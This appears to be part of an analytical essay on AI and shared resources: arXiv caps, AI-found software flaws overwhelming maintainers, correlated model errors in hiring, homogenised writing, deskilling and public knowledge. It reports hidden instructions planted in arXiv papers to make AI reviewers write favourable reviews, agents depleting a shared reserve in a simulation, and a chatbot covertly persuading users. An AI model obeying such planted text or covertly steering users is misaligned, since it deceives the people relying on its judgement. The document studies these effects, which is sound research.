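- In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist.

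A submission no longer shows that its author put in effort, so the first two rules rely on someone else's judgement instead. The third penalises carelessness, so it has no effect on a dull paper whose author has checked every reference.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Moderators had previously restricted unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8% a month.

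One month is too little to judge by, and the rise might have been larger without the cap. But there are good reasons to doubt that the cap can hold down the total. It limits only how many papers each person submits, so 25,000 people sending two each would still produce 50,000. It also applies to the submitter and not to every author, so large collaborations can have different co-authors take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. The cap may still share the moderators' time more fairly, which was arXiv's main aim.

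Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has limited the scientific record to what its volunteers have time to handle. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now go from a question to a result in days, and rejected papers also count towards the limit. This is a real drawback for anyone who can produce three good papers a month. Probably few people can do that now, though AI will increase the number. Without a limit, however, their papers would wait in the same queue as everyone else's. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

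### Software flaws found faster than people can fix them

An arXiv moderator can reject a weak paper and lose little. Software maintainers, who are often unpaid, risk more by dismissing a report of a security flaw. A real flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and attackers can also use AI to look for it.

Finding flaws has clear benefits. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model searched 25 open-source projects. The model found protections that had silently stopped working, and weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to remote computers.

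Repairs have not kept pace with the flaws that AI finds in software. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, of which 217 were marked "fixed". In the preceding eight weeks the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had predicted this rise because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report the same flaw.

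VulnCheck, a security company and persistent critic of the project, compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. This makes the backlog look worse than it is, because most of the findings have never reached a maintainer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, in addition to the 217 that were fixed. About 4% of reported flaws have therefore been fixed, compared with 0.6% of all findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is out of date. Even if the true number of fixes were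 several times higher, far more flaws would have been found than fixed.

Part of the backlog builds up before any reports reach maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws and its staff had reviewed about 6,000. It describes human checking as the bottleneck. That bottleneck also protected maintainers by limiting how many reports they received.

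Maintainers have changed how they accept reports. The best-known case is curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of devices and websites. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had described genuine vulnerabilities. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, which removed one reason to submit AI-written guesses.

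Anthropic says that maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality bug reports. Better reports do not shorten the queue, because a maintainer can simply close a false report but must write, test and release a repair for a true one. Anthropic's new scanning service is opt-in, so each project can at least decide whether to receive the reports. VulnCheck complains that the service moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the projects.

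### What employers can still infer from a letter

The best evidence on the lost signal comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them, and measured how closely each written application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay noticeably more for a worker with a tailored application before AI writing tools spread, but not afterwards.

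Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of this market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a measurement of what has happened.

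*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the same site after it introduced a tool that drafts cover letters. Workers with access to the tool wrote better-tailored letters and got more replies, so each had good reason to use it. But across the site, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 51%, even though only a minority of applications used the tool. A worker who still spent hours on a letter got less credit for it because others used the tool. Employers gave more weight to reviews from past jobs, which is reasonable for them but probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

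Help with writing does not always destroy information. In a randomised trial among nearly half a million job seekers, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) found that software that corrected the writing in résumés raised applicants' chance of being hired by 8%, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. The software mostly made real qualifications easier to read, rather than producing letters that implied hours of interest in a particular job.

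Public bodies face the same choice between openness and delay. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, reported in 2025 that one researcher had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, and limited each researcher to six a year. A complaints office can hardly limit complaints in the same way. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. This does not show that AI caused more complaints or made them worse. Some may come from people with a good case who could not have put it in writing before.

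### Letting AI do the reading

AI that can write the submissions may also be able to read them. In the queue example, doubling the office's capacity to 200 would cut the wait at 95 arrivals from eight hours to 23 minutes. If arrivals then doubled in two years, as they have at arXiv, the wait would rise to four hours, still half the original wait.

A hiring experiment gives this reply its best support. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The AI gave every applicant a live interview, which produced new evidence about them in place of the letter, so it did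 more than speed up reading.

Results for scientific review are less clear. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) gave AI feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, which became longer and more specific. The feedback improved the quality of reviews but took up more of the reviewers' time. Both experiments used older models, so they may understate what AI could do now.

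Senders can also exploit the use of AI to read submissions in new ways. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. An AI system and the person responsible may also disagree about what matters. VulnCheck quotes a claim in Anthropic's ledger that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are genuine. But of the 25 reports from the new scanner that curl's maintainers had assessed, they had rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-tested one, and the two figures cover different sets of reports. Still, a maintainer who let an AI system decide would have accepted a good deal of work that the project did not think worth doing.

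Using AI to read submissions seems most promising where it can test the sender or check a claim directly, for instance by running code that triggers the reported flaw. It helps less when the institution lacks capacity for a later step, such as repairing the flaw.

### AI agents and a shared reserve

AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, could remove the remaining human limit on how many submissions arrive. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents use a shared resource. Each run put four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users for 24 rounds. Each user had 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so together they were 11 kWh short per round. They could draw on a shared 60 kWh reserve that started half full.

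The reserve refilled by the same rule as the fish stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model, fastest when half full and not at all when empty. The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply going. They also warned that heavy use could reduce what the reserve later provided for the whole group, but did not ask the agents to protect the reserve. The agents could see the reserve's level but could not communicate.

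The researchers kept demand fixed and changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, over ten runs for each model.

| Fastest refill per round (demand: 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

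In the last row, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents then needed expensive backup power, over 90% of it in the second half of the run. Yet the gap between demand and refill was only 1.83 kWh a round, so each user could have closed it by giving up less than 5% of its nightly demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it, much as the agents did, at 90%. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the depletion. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, though poor planning or a failure to understand the refill rule would look the same. Telling the models to reason for longer reduced the shortfall from 46% to 10% for Gemini but did not help the other two.

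The full experiment of 180 runs shows that agents can follow reasonable instructions at every step and still exhaust a shared resource, and that testing one agent's answers individually would not reveal this. It doesn't show how often this happens outside a simulation. Two of the three models were small, cheap versions, every group consisted of identical copies, and the agents had no way to agree on a limit. Communication helped in Ostrom's experiments with people, but this study did not test it or any other remedy.

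Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, name public databases, open-source code and computing power as real resources that agents already share. They offer these as a reason for research and do not measure any depletion. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, add that the remedy depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs all of them can set a limit, but on the open internet no central authority can, and an organisation that restrains its own agents cannot restrain anyone else's.

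Unlike a journal, the reserve in the experiment also had no one screening requests. Each agent received everything it asked for until the reserve ran short, and then every agent received the same fraction of its request.

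## Many users relying on the same few models

AI use can also reduce the variety in people's judgements, which is harder to notice than an overloaded journal. People who work things out separately make different mistakes, so it helps to average or compare their answers. If they all consult the same model, each person may get a better answer while the group as a whole does worse.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

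Suppose 100 forecasters estimate the size of the next wheat harvest, and each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10%. If their errors are independent, most of the overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the average forecast has a typical error of only 1%. In general, if each of n errors has variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

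If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. This comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². Adding forecasters shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. With a correlation of 0.25 and a typical error of 10% per forecast, the average of 100 forecasts has a typical error of about 5%, no better than the average of four independent ones.

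Now suppose an AI model has a typical error of 5% and gives everyone the same forecast. Each forecaster who adopts it halves their own error.

| Forecasters using the model | Typical individual error, averaged over the group | Typical error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 5.0% |

Every forecaster has improved, but a grain buyer who relies on the average now faces an error five times as large. The first two adopters make the average slightly more accurate, and it becomes less accurate than before only with the fifth, so a trial with a handful of users would show only benefits. If the buyer knew which forecasts came from the model, counting the model once and weighting it properly would cut the error with 50 adopters from 2.6% to about 1.4%.

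### Ten employers and one screening model

When employers' errors are independent, an applicant wrongly rejected by one may still be accepted by another. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable candidate 20% of the time. The probability that all ten reject the same candidate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, if their errors are independent, but 20% if they share one model.

In either case, a candidate gets an average of two wrong rejections from ten applications, so an auditor who checked each employer separately would see no difference. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that the usual advice to apply to more places gives much less protection when errors are correlated. The extra harm comes from all the employers choosing the same tool, and the developer may not be able to fix it like a defect, because 20% may be the lowest achievable error rate.

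### Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem

Critics of shared algorithms had often compared them to fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, including to the employers who use it.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

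The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second then prefers a fresh ranking to the list its rival has just used.
- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate, on average, if its rival's ranking was less accurate.

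Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet both firms would hire better people if they both used recruiters instead.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its recruiters, because their judgments are independent of the rival's. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would switch. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. But it would do better still if both firms used recruiters, because a rival using recruiters is less likely to take the best candidate. So at this accuracy, both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, yet both are still worse off than if both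 used recruiters.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less than if both had used recruiters. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can also construct cases where the total value of the hires turns negative. The result also depends on the kind of ranking errors. Under one standard model of these errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms may gain from it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. The theorem therefore shows that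 such a loss is possible but gives little reason to expect a large one.

### How closely current models' errors match

In practice, employers can choose among many models, which would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

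Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones. A few of the shared "errors" may also be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if three good forecasters all put the chance of rain at 70% and it stays dry, they all err by the same amount. A comparison with human forecasters on the same questions would show how much of the correlation is specific to AI.

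Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all firms used the same model and job description, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interview were unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were harmful.

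Kim and colleagues' results change when each firm has one job to fill. About the same number of people were hired whichever models the firms used. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms shared a model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sharing also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. An applicant who sent 30 instead of one was about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as the theorem suggests. They did best with the latest model from each of several companies, even though these models made more similar errors than a random mix, so accuracy mattered more to firms than variety in this case.

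Shared errors are more worrying when they affect the same group of people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants with relevant qualifications, but it also increased the share of applicants rejected by every model from 5.6% to 17.3%.

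Much of that increase may reflect agreement about who was better qualified. But Bone and colleagues made eight versions of each test profile that differed only in the race, gender and age they signalled. The share rejected everywhere ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across these groups. Qualifications can't explain that gap, which was mainly due to age.

### Stories, essays and metaphors

People who use AI to write may also produce less varied work. The best-known early evidence is an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, published in *Science Advances* in 2024. Some participants wrote short stories unaided, while others could use plot ideas from an AI model. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative and enjoyable, but those stories were more similar to one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma, since each writer gains while readers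 as a group get less novelty.

Later studies mostly found the same effect. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes two of them. In one, ideas that people generated with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas from human brainstorming. In the other, human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. The second study compares people's writing with writing by AI alone, so it probably overstates the effect on people who use AI for help. The pattern also appeared before chatbots. The review of AI and jobs reports a study of 52,000 chess players whose game improved with AI feedback while their opening moves became more alike.

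The most prominent claim that current models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

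Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores have no proper baseline. The original paper compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. But two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Some similarity remains after allowing for this, since pairs of answers in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

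The river metaphor doesn't show that AI has narrowed anyone's imagination either, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues found it in 80.5% of the answers from a newer set of 15 models, but nobody has measured how often people would choose it under the same conditions. The researchers tried a small pilot with paid online participants but abandoned it because they suspected that AI had written most of the replies. As with fish stocks, the human baseline is becoming harder to recover because nobody recorded it in time.

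### Whether repeated exposure shifts opinion

A shared model could also reduce variety by gradually changing what its users believe. If millions of people talk every day to a chatbot with a slight political lean, it might barely change each person's views but still have a large effect on an election. Random influences on voters largely cancel out, as independent errors do, but the chatbot's small effects would add up because they all push in the same direction.

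*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested part of this idea on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

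The large effect fits other evidence that AI is persuasive when people take the time to argue with it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. But a chatbot can't make its users stay for a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments.

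The covert result weakens the claim that small influences must add up to a large one. Whether they do depends on how long each influence lasts. An effect of 1 point every eight weeks would add up to 6.5 points in a year if none of it faded, but would never exceed 2 points if half of it faded every eight weeks. An eight-week experiment can't distinguish these cases. That would require following the same users for much longer. The topic may also have come up too rarely for the chatbot to have much effect. And because the chatbot opposed whatever each person already thought, it pushed people in different directions, so the experiment did not measure the effect of pushing a whole electorate in the same direction, where even a 1-point shift could decide a close vote.

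AI may influence people's decisions much more when they have no settled view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in inferring cause and effect from data analysed a policy with the help of an AI agent. For each of four technical choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices.

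A lean shared by many agents is a more serious concern than covert political argument. If a hundred research teams used agents with the same lean, their studies would tend to agree, and a reader might mistake that agreement for a hundred independent confirmations. The researchers assigned the leans at random, so their experiment does not show that agents in ordinary use lean the same way.

### How much variety there was, and how to restore it

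The limited evidence available suggests that people vary more than models do. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. In hiring, Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which employers on average discriminated against Black applicants, but to widely varying degrees, so an applicant turned away by one biased firm could still find a fairer one. Still, people were never fully independent. Employers already relied on the same exams and famous universities, and writers already used the same metaphors, so comparisons with random guessing exaggerate how much shared models change.

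Another reply is that the sameness comes from how people use AI and is easy to reverse. This is fairly convincing for creative work. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using plots from ten different AI personas, and the writers' stories converged less. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But it did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a few combinations of tasks, users and AI systems, so it is too early to say how widely either the loss of diversity or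 the remedy applies.

Companies that run chatbots can make such changes for everyone, and writers have reason to want them because a story that resembles everyone else's is hard to sell. Personalisation might also help if it changed the ideas as well as the tone.

Prompts and personas are less likely to correct a shared mistake about facts or about who deserves an interview. The obvious remedy is for users to choose different models, which in Kim and colleagues' simulation reduced the share of applicants with no interview from 75% to about 20%. But an employer has little reason to pick a less accurate model for the sake of variety, because it would make worse hires while most of the benefit went to applicants whom other firms had wrongly rejected.

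## Loss of the practice that produces skills and public knowledge

Ordinary work often has useful by-products that nobody pays for. A junior lawyer who checks 500 contracts for a firm also learns to recognise an unusual clause. When a programmer asks about a bug on a public website, the answer stays there for anyone who meets the same bug later. If AI does the work instead, the firm saves money and the programmer saves time straight away. People notice the lack of a trained lawyer or a public answer only years later, and often they had no part in the decision to use AI.

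Expertise and public knowledge are shared stocks that decline when people stop adding to them. That makes them more like the Ithaca railway, which closed because too few people used it, than like Hardin's overgrazed pasture.

### How existing experts can hide the decline

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) calls a profession's pool of deep expertise its "cognitive commons". Employers used to replenish this pool without intending to, because they hired beginners to do the simple work and the beginners learned from doing it. An employer that gives this work to AI keeps the whole saving and can still hire experienced people whom other employers trained. If most employers do this, eventually there will be too few experienced people to hire.

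Lovett argues that the decline is hard to see because existing experts keep working as well as before. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 beginners a year, who become experts after ten years and retire 40 years after starting. It then has 30,000 experts. If employers halve their intake in 2026, the number of experts doesn't change until 2036, when it starts to fall by 500 a year. By the end of 2045 it has fallen to 25,000. If employers then return to taking 1,000 beginners a year, the number still falls to 20,000 by the end of 2055, because the smaller intakes of the previous ten years have yet to qualify. In this example the response lag is at least ten years, even if everyone reacts as soon as the first shortage appears.

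Employers might not wait that long. Lovett relies on the economist Gary Becker's point that firms underinvest in skills that workers can take elsewhere. But Becker also argued that workers may pay for such training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn, and an expected shortage of experts would give them more reason to. This works less well for people who can't afford years of low pay.

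The argument also applies only to occupations where AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn and where there is no good way to learn those tasks outside work. Software development and financial analysis fit these conditions better than nursing or plumbing. Lovett says that expertise is still healthy in most professions but predicts that it will decline. Testing that prediction means checking whether people who use AI lose skills or fail to learn them, and whether employers are hiring fewer beginners because of AI.

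### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight possible growths at the end of 2021, with the AI on or off depending on the day. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the change: −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill.

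However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, and the patients were somewhat different. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors were simply in more of a hurry. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that critics also object that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

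The results with AI raise a similar doubt. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

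| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this gain disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial is too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland.

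Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less attentive while they rely on AI and recover once it is gone. Patients would still be at risk when the system fails, but the profession would not lose its expertise. A three-year Japanese study they also discuss found that detection without AI held steady, though growing experience may have offset any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

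### What learners miss

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. In a trial with high-school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers using an unfamiliar code library. Anthropic reports that those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer supervising AI most needs. Using AI did not save a significant amount of time.

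Even a few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant while they practised fractions for about ten minutes, then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which had 585 participants after exclusions, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group.

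The loss varied with what people asked for. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People who had access to AI but chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the control group. Choosing not to use an assistant is unlikely to improve people's skill with fractions, so the groups probably differed in motivation from the start. That difference may also explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. Participants were also paid the same whether or not their answers were right, which gave them little reason to persist.

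These trials show what people fail to learn or practise in a session or a few weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the trials do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

A longer trial with patent lawyers had more mixed results. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some lawyers access to AI for three months and then tested everyone without it. Among 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, those who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average on the unaided test, according to the newsletter The Signal. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that only the senior lawyers outperformed their control group. The juniors did no better than theirs on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. AI may therefore have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. This fits Lovett's concern fairly well,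 because the lawyers who benefited most already had the expertise.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from a large US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The first version, in August 2025, reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. An update with data from October 2022 to September 2025 put the fall at 16%. Lovett notes that over the same period employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by more than 8%. The decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks outright, and was weaker or absent where it mostly helps people do them.

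AI is not the only possible cause. US interest rates rose from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in mid-2023, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. Many had also hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. Advertised jobs for software developers peaked early in 2022 and were already falling when ChatGPT came out that November. October 2022 is therefore an unusually high baseline for young programmers, and some of the later fall would probably have happened without AI.

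The payroll study removes part of this effect by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, so a shock that made a company cut all its staff equally would not show up as an effect of AI. The pattern also remained when the researchers left out computing occupations. But higher interest rates may lead a company to cancel new products while keeping its sales staff, which would mainly cut exposed jobs. The difference between age groups does not rule out this explanation either, because companies in difficulty often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people first.

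Broader data show little change. In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption of the US labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark during the first two years of widespread use. Both results are compatible with a decline confined to young people in a few occupations, which would barely affect a national average. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, but the 16% likely also reflects interest rates and earlier overhiring.

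Fewer people are also preparing for such jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, after falling roughly 7% the year before, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard (2026). Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the two years. Press reports link the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, who have also faced stricter visa rules. US computer science enrolment also fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000, then recovered when jobs returned. Most students put off in 2026 would have graduated around 2030, so the fall adds several years to the delay in Lovett's argument.

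### Public questions, private answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that six months after ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. The comparison matters because Stack Overflow had already been declining slowly for years. Experienced users cut back about as much as others, and the average quality of posts did not change, so the missing posts were not mainly duplicates or beginners' questions. By December 2025, programmers were asking fewer than 4,000 questions a month, 78% fewer than a year earlier, according to the news site DevClass.

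Wikipedia has lost much less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year before, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Its costs have also risen. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of its most expensive traffic came from programs that copy pages in bulk. AI developers rely on this free material for training, so they have an interest in its survival, but each can leave the others to pay for it.

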